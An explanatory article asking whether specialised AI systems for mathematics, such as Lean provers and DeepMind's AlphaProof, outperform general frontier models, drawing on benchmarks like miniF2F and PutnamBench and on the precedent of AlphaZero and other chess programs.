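# Can specialised AI systems for mathematics outperform general frontier models?

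## What counts as a specialised system, and what would it mean to outperform a general one?

AI systems for mathematics solve problems, write proofs and search for new examples, and some do only this. A *dedicated prover* is a model or system trained mainly or only to prove mathematical statements. A *general model* is a large language model trained for many kinds of task, including mathematics, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Dedicated provers and general models now do much of the same work, and it isn't obvious in advance which should do it better. Specialising in one task usually improves performance, but general models get far more money and data, and they have kept improving at tasks they weren't built for.

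Comparing specialised and general systems takes care, because a system can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Most published scores are also for a kind of proof that few people outside the field have seen.

### Informal and formal proof

An *informal proof* is the kind mathematicians publish. It is written in prose and symbols and leaves out the easy steps, and a reader checks it by following the argument. A *formal proof* spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, in a language that a computer can check. Most AI-written formal proofs are now in *Lean*, a programming language and proof checker. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). The small Lean theorem below, adapted from Delta Lab AI's *Introduction* to the language, states that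 if n is even, then so is m times n.

```
theorem even_product (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h   -- n = k + k for some k
  use m * k             -- claim: m * n = m * k + m * k
  rw [hk]               -- put k + k in place of n
  ring                  -- ordinary algebra finishes it
```

The first line is the statement, and everything after `by` is the proof. Lean keeps a record, the *proof state*, of what the writer may assume and what remains to prove, and each line of the proof changes it. The first step uses the assumption that n is even to introduce k, which is half of n. The next proposes m × k as half of m × n, which leaves an equation to prove. After the substitution, `ring`, an automatic procedure for algebra, proves the equation. If the writer had proposed m + k instead, `ring` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

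Both `Even` and `ring` come from *Mathlib*, the shared library of mathematics formalised in Lean. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can cite.

Lean translates the finished proof into a minimal language and passes it to a *kernel*, a small program that checks it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is kept small and separate so that nobody has to trust the rest of the software. According to the Lean reference manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

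What a Lean proof establishes depends heavily on those definitions and axioms. Lean does not check whether an added axiom is true, and its manual gives an example in which a false one yields a proof that 2 = 5. Cheating of that sort is fairly easy to detect, but it is harder to be sure that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

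That slip would do little harm, since no proof of the resulting statement could pass. A slip that makes a theorem easier is worse, because a proof can pass while proving something nobody wanted. Experts can usually, but not always, spot the problem by reading the statement. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. Around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. The same post also covers the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

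*Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, which people used to do by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, by Hales's account, whereas Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that people no longer need to write Lean, since AI will generate it. So fluency in a formal language, once the obvious mark of a specialised system, no longer distinguishes dedicated provers from general models.

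### The standard benchmarks

Researchers compare provers on fixed sets of formal statements. The oldest of the three in common use is miniF2F, which contains 488 formalised problems from school mathematics and from contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad (Zheng, Han and Polu, *MiniF2F*, 2021). When a contest problem asks for "all numbers such that...", miniF2F generally supplies the answer and leaves only the proof, which can be much easier than also having to find the answer. In late 2025, *Ax-Prover* (2025) described the set as saturated, meaning that the best systems had little left to gain on it.

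miniF2F also had errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half the problems, and that 16 could not be proved as written. The paper also tested the full process from English problem to checked proof, using an autoformaliser with a reported accuracy of about 97% and a prover that scored 70.8% on miniF2F. Together they got 34.8% right when the results were compared with the original problems. Part of the drop came from the autoformaliser. Its 97% accuracy had been judged by another language model, and human reviewers put it at 66%. The prover also did worse on faithful translations, because many of miniF2F's formal statements were easier than the original problems. The corrected version, miniF2F-v2, is a better test, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

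PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam Competition, the leading undergraduate mathematics contest in North America. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 640 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4 proved one of them in Lean, with ten attempts at each. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that a system called Aleph proved all 672 problems in the enlarged set in August 2026. Aleph also found 28 formal statements that did not match the English versions, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted every correction.

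Contest problems are self-contained, but working mathematicians build on definitions they made recently. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) tests models on 762 theorems from real Lean projects and textbooks, each of which depends on material that should not have been in the model's training data. The text preceding each theorem averages about 18,700 tokens (pieces of words), compared with roughly 150 for the contest benchmark miniF2F. Hu and colleagues found that miniF2F does not capture the ability to use such context, so a high score on it may not carry over to theorems that depend on context.

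### How a language model becomes specialised

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights each time to make the right token more likely. They can then *fine-tune* it by continuing this training on text from a single domain. This makes the model better at that domain, but sometimes worse at others.

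An early experiment with computer code shows how large the effect of specialised training can be. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave a general GPT model with 12 billion weights one attempt at each of 164 small programming problems, and it solved none. After further training on public Python code, a model of the same size solved 28.8%. Another round of training, on only correct standalone functions, raised that to 37.7%. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on English gave no better final result than starting from scratch, though training was faster. They suspected that their 159 gigabytes of code were enough to make the head start irrelevant. Human-written Lean is far scarcer (Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines), so this last finding probably doesn't apply to dedicated provers.

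In *reinforcement learning* on checked answers, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make the right ones more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. In mathematics, the program might compare a final number with the known answer, or it might be Lean, which can check an entire proof. Developers of general models use this method as heavily as developers of provers do, so it does not distinguish the two kinds of system either.

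### Four things that can be specialised

At least four things could distinguish a specialised system from a general one: the model's weights, the language it writes, the search and tools around it, and the class of problems it accepts. *Proof search* means systematically exploring many possible steps or whole proofs, with a model to suggest them and a checker to test them. A *scaffold* is the program around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and feeds back errors. For instance, in ProofBench, a test that Epoch AI describes, models can search Mathlib and run code over up to 40 turns per problem.

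Here is how four familiar types of system compare.

| System | Weights | Language | Search and tools | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's olympiad geometry program | Geometry only | Its own geometry notation | A symbolic geometry engine | Euclidean geometry |
| A Lean prover such as Goedel-Prover-V2 | Further training on Lean proofs | Lean | Repeated attempts, often with Lean's error messages | Anything one can state in Lean |
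| A general coding agent with Lean tools | General | Any, with Lean for this job | Lean and Mathlib search | Any |
| A chatbot | General | Mostly prose | General tools or none | Any |

AlphaGeometry is narrow in every column, the chatbot is narrow in none, and people disagree about the rows in between. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, divide the field into "problem-specific" and "general-purpose" modelling. They count language models trained only for mathematics as general-purpose because such models work across many areas of mathematics. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, classify Goedel-Prover-V2 as "Lean specialized" and contrast it with general models. Both choices are reasonable, so one could cite the same result as a win for either specialised or general systems.

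Aleph does well on contest mathematics, although Logical Intelligence fine-tuned its weights for a different subject, proving that computer programs behave correctly. The trading firm G-Research instead ran general coding agents on PutnamBench with fairly simple instructions. According to G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025), the best setup found 213 proofs by December 2025, enough for third place on the leaderboard at the time. The agents had a specialised checker to work with, which qualifies any claim that this was a victory for general models. When two systems differ in both weights and tools, we can't tell from their scores alone which difference caused the gap.

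### Three senses of "outperform"

Even when the systems are properly described, one might outperform another in different senses. It might solve harder problems with unlimited spending, solve more problems per dollar, or fail less often, which matters to a mathematician who hands over a lemma and wants a proof back quickly.

The system that solves the most problems may not be the most economical. Aleph's perfect score on PutnamBench shows how many problems it can solve when the budget is raised for the ones it fails. Logical Intelligence began with a limit of $100 per problem, restarted the failures with $300, then $1,000, and solved the last few with another $500 each. The average cost was $73.98 a problem, and the most expensive problem cost $1,468.74. With a flat limit of $100, the score would have been lower. Klingner and colleagues likewise found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7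 were the most accurate models in their test, while Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS-120B were the most economical, at under a cent per correct proof. All four are general models, so accuracy and economy can favour different systems even when none of them is specialised.

For reliability the usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Running exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c that succeed, and compute

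$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a prover makes 10 attempts at a theorem and 2 succeed. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of them include neither success, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Pass@1 is 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate of pass@3, 1 − 0.8³ or about 0.49, is biased. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the problems.

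The choice of k can greatly change a prover's score. A prover that succeeds once in 32 attempts has a pass@1 of about 3% and a pass@32 of 100%. Published values of k vary widely. Klingner and colleagues, who stopped at 32, mention results for one dedicated prover with k = 184 and for another with k = 8,192.

A high pass@k is also more useful in Lean than in prose. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to having an oracle pick the best of k samples. Their best code model solved 77.5% of problems when tests chose among 100 samples, but 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own confidence. Lean can serve as the oracle for formal proofs with little effort, whereas somebody has to read all k informal proofs.

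Scaffolds complicate the count further, because their attempts aren't independent. Klingner and colleagues therefore report a second measure, *refine@k*, in which the model is given its last failed proof and Lean's error message before each new try, up to k tries. Even this measure suits only simple scaffolds. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per PutnamBench problem, in runs that Logical Intelligence says launched each problem once. We would learn very little about either system by comparing such a run with a single answer from a bare model and counting each as one attempt.

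## Why do narrow programs beat general models at chess and Go?

Board games offer a precedent for specialised mathematical systems. Programs built only to play chess or Go are far better than any human, and the chess programs are also far better than general language models. DeepMind later adapted the method behind its best-known game program to Lean proofs in AlphaProof. How far the precedent applies to mathematics depends on why the narrow programs win. They differ from general models in their training, their search and the computation they need to assess a position, and a general model could in principle acquire some of those advantages.

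The *Elo rating* measures playing strength from results. A player rated $R_A$ who meets an opponent rated $R_B$ has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. Ratings from different pools of players aren't directly comparable, and several pools come up below.

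### How AlphaZero works

In 2017 the strongest chess programs were largely handmade. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the leading program, scored a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as king safety and pawn structure, each with a tuned weight. Stockfish searched tens of millions of positions per second, using *alpha-beta search* to drop a line of play as soon as another was provably better. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect endgame play. DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced all of this with a neural network, a general-purpose search and practice against itself.

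The network takes a position s and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, gives a probability for each possible move, which serves as an initial guess at what to play. The second, v, estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

A *Monte Carlo tree search* then improves on the first guess. It builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. Each *simulation* starts at the current position and goes down the tree, move by move, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds that evaluation to the running average of every move on the path. On the way down, it always picks the move a with the highest value of

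$$Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}, \qquad \text{where } C = 1.25 + \ln\left(1+\frac{N+1}{19652}\right)$$

This version of the formula, with AlphaZero's constants for board games, comes from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Here is what the terms mean:

- Qₐ is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through move a, on a scale from 0 to 1.
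- Pₐ is the network's probability for the move.
- nₐ is the number of times the search has tried the move from this position, and N is the total over all moves.
- C stays close to 1.25 until the visits run into the thousands, then grows slowly and gives the network's guess more influence.

The formula favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried. Suppose a position has two legal moves. The search has tried move A 96 times, with an average of 0.55 and a network probability of 0.9. It has tried move B 4 times, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.1. A scores about 0.67 and B about 0.75, so the search tries B next, even though B has a lower average and a lower probability. If three more tries leave B's average at 0.50, its score drops to 0.66 and the search goes back to A.

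During training AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move and counts how often it tried each option at the top of the tree. Those counts, as proportions **π**, are generally a better guide than **p**, because they reflect what happened further down. AlphaZero picks its move according to **π**, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

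$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's first guess and the search's choice, and the third discourages large weights. A better network improves the next search, which then provides a better target for the network to imitate. Training uses no human games, and the rules of the game determine every result.

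AlphaZero started from random weights and played 44 million games of chess against itself in 9 hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a first match of 100 games, at one minute per move, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the rest. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer match against Stockfish, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the others. After 12 hours of training in shogi (Japanese chess), it won 91.2% of games against Elmo, the champion program. After 13 days of training in Go, it won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program.

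AlphaZero scored about 57% against Stockfish at chess, equivalent to a lead of only about 50 Elo points, though frequent draws compress ratings at this level. The difference in search is more striking than the score. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, so the match didn't compare them at equal computing power.

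### A general method with narrow training

AlphaZero's results could also count as a success for general methods. Game-specific programming had worked well for decades, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a program could be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same algorithm, the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetries of the Go board to get eight times as much data from each position, and AlphaZero beat it without doing this.

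AlphaZero's training method was general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game, so each network was a specialist.

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, removed most of the remaining built-in knowledge. AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game was over. MuZero replaced all three uses with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board into an internal state, and another predicts the next internal state from the current one and a move. These states only have to support good predictions of the moves, the result and any points scored along the way, so they need not resemble a board.

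MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search, self-play and training on the search's choices. It still played its practice games in a real environment, which supplied the legal moves for the current position and the final result. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. The same algorithm beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari video games. So AlphaZero's strength didn't depend on written-down rules, provided there was an environment to practise in.

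Chess engines have since combined AlphaZero's ideas with more specialisation. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network built for speed. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, is usually its closest rival. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on one list of chess engines in April 2026.

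Leela has also beaten Stockfish in tournaments with a network designed for chess, so specialisation helped even between programs that were already specialised. Language models' standard ways of encoding position assume that nearby items matter most to each other, but opposite corners of a chessboard lie on the same diagonal and can matter a great deal. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that treats the 64 squares as its tokens and adjusts which squares it relates to each other according to where the pieces are. This network added over 100 Elo points to Leela, which went on to win a cup and two other events against fields that included Stockfish. For comparison, 14 months of development had gained Stockfish about 46 points.

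### Strong chess without search

AlphaZero had both narrow training and search, so we can't tell from its victories how much each contributed. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested narrow training without search. They used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, about 15 billion estimates in all. Then they trained *transformers*, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict those estimates. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the one with the best score.

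The largest of these networks had 270 million weights, which is small for a language model. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans resign lost positions while programs play on, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. When the network's top five moves all looked completely winning, Stockfish chose among them, because otherwise the network tended not to make progress towards finishing the game.

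They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with search switched off. In the table, "move probabilities" means playing the move the network gives the highest probability, and "values" means playing the move with the best predicted outcome.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (400 simulations) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (400 simulations) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
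| 270-million-weight transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16 (1.5 seconds per move) | – | – | 2935 |

Search with 400 simulations per move added between 440 and 480 points to the value networks. Without search, AlphaZero's and Leela's value networks differ by 426 points, so better training helped about as much as search did.

All of these networks learned from search. Stockfish searched to produce the transformer's 15 billion training labels, and AlphaZero's network learned to imitate AlphaZero's search. Search during training can partly replace search during play, but search is still needed at some stage.

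### How well general models play

General models were poor at chess until recently. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) first tested them against an opponent that moved at random. A model could ask to see the board and the list of legal moves, and it lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid action. Only models trained for extended reasoning scored above 50%. Models without that training won 0.7% of their games on average, and 72% of their games ended because they couldn't follow the instructions. The strongest model that played against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 on a low-effort setting, had a rating of about 758.

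By April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the same test with 1511, up from 1087 for the previous leader, GPT-5, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. In late 2026 ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard that uses Lichess's scale for slow games, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 11th place at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 14th at 1867. General models can rate higher, as the model in eighth place had 2025. The ratings are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5.2 had played only 11 games, and its plausible range ran from 1637 to 2098. ChessBenchLLM sets its scale using engines with fixed ratings. It also converts the results to the ratings that human tournament players use, with a warning that the conversion is rough. On that scale GPT-6 Astra is at around 1763, the level of a decent club player.

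Unlike chess engines, which never make illegal moves, general models still attempt them, though now only rarely. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (January 2026) found that 14.4% of answers from a Claude Opus model weren't properly written moves, against 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. On ChessBenchLLM, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves were legal, and 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game would be 18% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Claude Fable 5.2.

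Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle also run public contests between general models. o3 won the first chess exhibition in 2025. The news site Chessdom reported that the organisers allowed only text input for the accompanying ranking, with no tools and no check on whether moves were legal. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings by February 2026. These rankings compare general models only with each other, so they don't show how any of them would do against a chess engine.

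GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1996 is about 950 points below the 2940 that Ruoss and colleagues measured for Stockfish 16 on Lichess, where it played other programs with 1.5 seconds per move. This comparison is somewhat fairer than using Stockfish's 3652 rating, which is on a different scale from GPT-6 Astra's. With a 950-point gap, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to score around 4 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish. The estimate is rough because Stockfish's rating comes from fast games and GPT-6 Astra's from slow ones, and Stockfish is stronger with more time.

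### Where the gap comes from

At least four things could explain a gap of this size, and they have different implications for mathematics.

*Training on the game* probably matters most. The 270-million-weight transformer did almost no search, yet its rating against programs was about 540 points above that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older general model that played chess unusually well. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 1755, while the more capable GPT-4 of the time struggled to finish a game without an illegal move. General ability can't explain that difference, so something about the training or the format of the game must. Training also helped in *ChessArena*, where Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general model with 8 billion weights on chess, and it approached the level of much larger reasoning models.

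If this is the main cause, more chess training could narrow the gap without turning general models into specialists. They are weak at chess partly because their developers haven't trained them hard on it, but developers have much more reason to train them on mathematics.

*Unlimited practice data* makes so much training possible. Every chess position is a new problem and every game ends with an exact result, so producing more data takes only computing. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, their larger networks memorised the data and did worse on new positions, but this problem disappeared with a million games. A program can also play against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

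*Search during play* adds several hundred points, going by the table above. General models can instead write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and Kolasani and colleagues found that more reasoning improved results. But a general model has to do this in words and keep track of the board as it goes, whereas an engine's search tracks the board without error.

The less computing a program needs to assess each position, the more positions it can search in a given time on the same hardware. Leela's chess-specific network needs about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per position. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token it writes, so a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights would need 200 billion for a single token. With the computing that model would use to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, Leela's network could assess about 260,000 positions.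 Leela's network also needs less computing than more general networks of a similar size. In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues, it played slightly better than Ruoss and colleagues' transformer with about a fiftieth of the computing per move.

Of the four factors, a general model is least likely to overcome the amount of computation needed per position. A network that also has to write English and computer code can't easily be as small as one that only has to evaluate chess positions. The other three depend more on developers' choices and on whether the subject allows exact checking of results and unlimited practice.

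A general model with access to a computer could also match Stockfish by running it, since the program is free and the model could pass it each position and copy out the reply. The model could instead write its own engine. Either approach would shrink or close the gap, so a contest meant to measure a model's own play has to ban tools. Few users care how well a model plays without tools, though. Someone who only wants good moves has no reason to ban the engine. But a narrow program would still be choosing the moves, which matters to anyone asking whether such programs are still needed. This would be true even if the model wrote the engine itself, although no specialist would have been needed to build it.

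### Diplomacy

A good player of the board game Diplomacy has to find strong moves and persuade people. Seven players fight over a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and then they all reveal their orders at the same time. Promises aren't binding. Self-play alone doesn't teach a program to persuade people, because the program can settle on habits that human players don't share.

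In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a planner with a language model. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, then searched for orders that would do well against those predictions without straying too far from how people play. The language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents and placed in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

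Cicero needed both its planner and its language model, because a planner can't negotiate and a language model that imitates human messages has no reliable way of finding good orders. The language model was specialised, like the planner. Meta had fine-tuned it on messages from about 40,000 games of Diplomacy, though its fluent English came from general training.

General models now play some games of negotiation and bluff without a dedicated planner. In one of these games, Werewolf, a group tries to identify its hidden enemies purely by talking. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the public ranking in February 2026, and Kelly reports that they could spot players whose votes contradicted their statements. The ranking includes only general models, so it can't show whether a specialist built like Cicero would beat them.

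## Does the method that mastered chess and Go carry over to proving theorems?

Proving a theorem in Lean resembles playing chess. The rules are exact, the proof state corresponds to the position on the board, and a *tactic* (a proof step such as `ring`) corresponds to a move. Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, so a program can practise alone and learn from the results, as AlphaZero did. But Lean lacks several things that chess and Go provide.

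| | Chess and Go | Proofs in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and referee | Exact | Exact |
| Moves | A list of legal moves, rarely more than a few hundred | Any text that Lean accepts as a step |
| Result | Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss | A proof succeeds, or time runs out and the question stays open |
| Practice | One starting position and an opponent of equal strength | No built-in supply of problems |
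| New concepts | Never needed | Lemmas, and sometimes new definitions |
| Aim | Fixed by the rules | Someone has to decide which theorems are worth proving |

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented attempt to overcome these differences. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Earlier provers of this type include HyperTree Proof Search, which *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) credits with bringing AlphaZero-style training to theorem proving.

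### Choosing from an unlimited set of moves

A chess program can assign a probability to every legal move, but AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic because a tactic can contain any formula. Instead, its network, a transformer with 3 billion weights, takes the proof state as input and generates candidate tactics, much as a language model continues a sentence. The network also estimates how many steps remain. At each new state, the search samples six tactics, discards any that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same state.

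AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random moves produce a complete game. But random text almost never produces a valid tactic, so AlphaProof had to start from human work. DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there.

The search decides which tactic to explore next with a version of AlphaZero's formula. It picks the tactic a in state s with the highest value of

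$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a|s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad \text{where } Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

As before, N counts visits, π is the network's probability for the tactic, and c controls how much the search explores. The new part is Q. V is the negative of the estimated number of steps left in the proof, so shorter proofs score higher. Hubert and colleagues give γ as 0.99 in the supplement to their paper. A tactic on a 10-step path to the goal then has a Q of 0.91, and one on a 50-step path has a Q of 0.61.

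The supplement also sets τ at 200, which nearly eliminates the differences between the network's ratings at this stage. A tactic that the network rates at 90% enters the formula as 0.999, and one rated at 0.1% enters as 0.966. The network therefore influences the search mainly by determining which six tactics the search considers.

A state can get another batch of six tactics if the search keeps returning to it. After n batches, it gets the next one when n is at most 0.01 × N^0.6, where N is the number of visits, so the second batch arrives after about 2,150 visits. Many of the tests allowed only 4,000 simulations in total, so most states never got a second batch. Sampling made it possible to search an unlimited set of moves, but the search could miss a good tactic that the network rarely generates.

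### Learning when most attempts fail

AlphaZero learns from a lost game of chess that the losing side's positions were worse than they looked. A failed attempt at a proof is much less informative, because the statement may be false or the search may have stopped just short of a proof.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it uses, so its network learns to predict the length of the remaining proof. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proving, the network predicts only the length of the longest part's proof. Hubert and colleagues note that adding the lengths together would be more natural, but that using only the longest encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The search then favours the part that looks hardest, since proving the others is no use if that one fails.

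These estimates guide the search before a proof is complete, but AlphaProof still needs complete proofs to learn from. DeepMind discarded failed attempts, so a theorem contributed nothing to the network's training until AlphaProof had proved or disproved it. If all the practice problems had been too hard, AlphaProof would have learned nothing from them.

Having no opponent does make the search easier in one way, because AlphaProof never has to commit to a move and deal with the reply, as AlphaZero does. It can keep a single search tree for the whole attempt and return to any earlier state.

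### Supplying problems of the right difficulty

Without an opponent that improved alongside it, AlphaProof needed a huge collection of problems and a way of choosing among them.

DeepMind built the collection by autoformalisation. It fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, to translate problems into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. When the model translated a problem that experts had already translated, AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. If it succeeded, the model's version became further training data. The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, often with several versions of the same problem.

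Many of the translations were wrong. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt, and only 33.3% in combinatorics. AlphaProof could use even the wrong ones, because its task was to prove *or disprove* each statement. If a translation of "every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves out "greater than 2", the result is false, but finding the counterexample is still useful training.

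A program called the matchmaker chose the problems and decided at random whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove the statement on each attempt. It strongly favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and almost never chose ones AlphaProof had mastered. The limit on simulations per attempt started at 250 and rose by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000. Favouring problems with mixed results serves roughly the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in chess.

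The method let AlphaProof improve far beyond its human examples. By the end of training, it had settled all but a fraction of the collection, and its results on separate test problems had risen throughout. As in chess, better training also replaced some of the search. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, and earlier versions couldn't match that even with vastly more. But these comparisons vary the amount of training and search, so they don't measure how much disproof or the matchmaker contributed.

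The supply of problems was also more limited than in self-play. All 80 million statements came from problems that people had written, and AlphaProof had nearly used them up. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's specialised chips), compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

### Practising on variants of one problem

When a problem resisted a long search, AlphaProof could train further on that problem alone. DeepMind calls this *test-time reinforcement learning*. It works like this:

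1. Gemini receives the difficult theorem and examples drawn from 791 pairs of problems and variants. It then writes new variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations, analogous problems and possible lemmas.
2. Another program adds variants by systematically altering the theorem's assumptions or conclusion.
3. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, over up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of valid Lean statements for each theorem.
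4. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants along with the original, and updates its network after each success. It stops when it solves the original.

This is meant to provide problems of the right difficulty when the general collection has none close enough. It also makes the network extremely specialised, because each set of weights is adapted to the theorems being attempted.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 problems from PutnamBench. They had kept both sets out of its training.

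| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the table's last row, training on variants raised both scores by about 15 percentage points over the longest search, but it used 1,000 times as much computing. For each tenfold increase in computing, search gained a little over 4 points on average, and training on variants gained a little over 5. The table has no search longer than 12 TPU-hours, so it doesn't show whether search alone would have kept improving at the same rate. Hubert and colleagues argue that training on variants often solves problems that more search can't.

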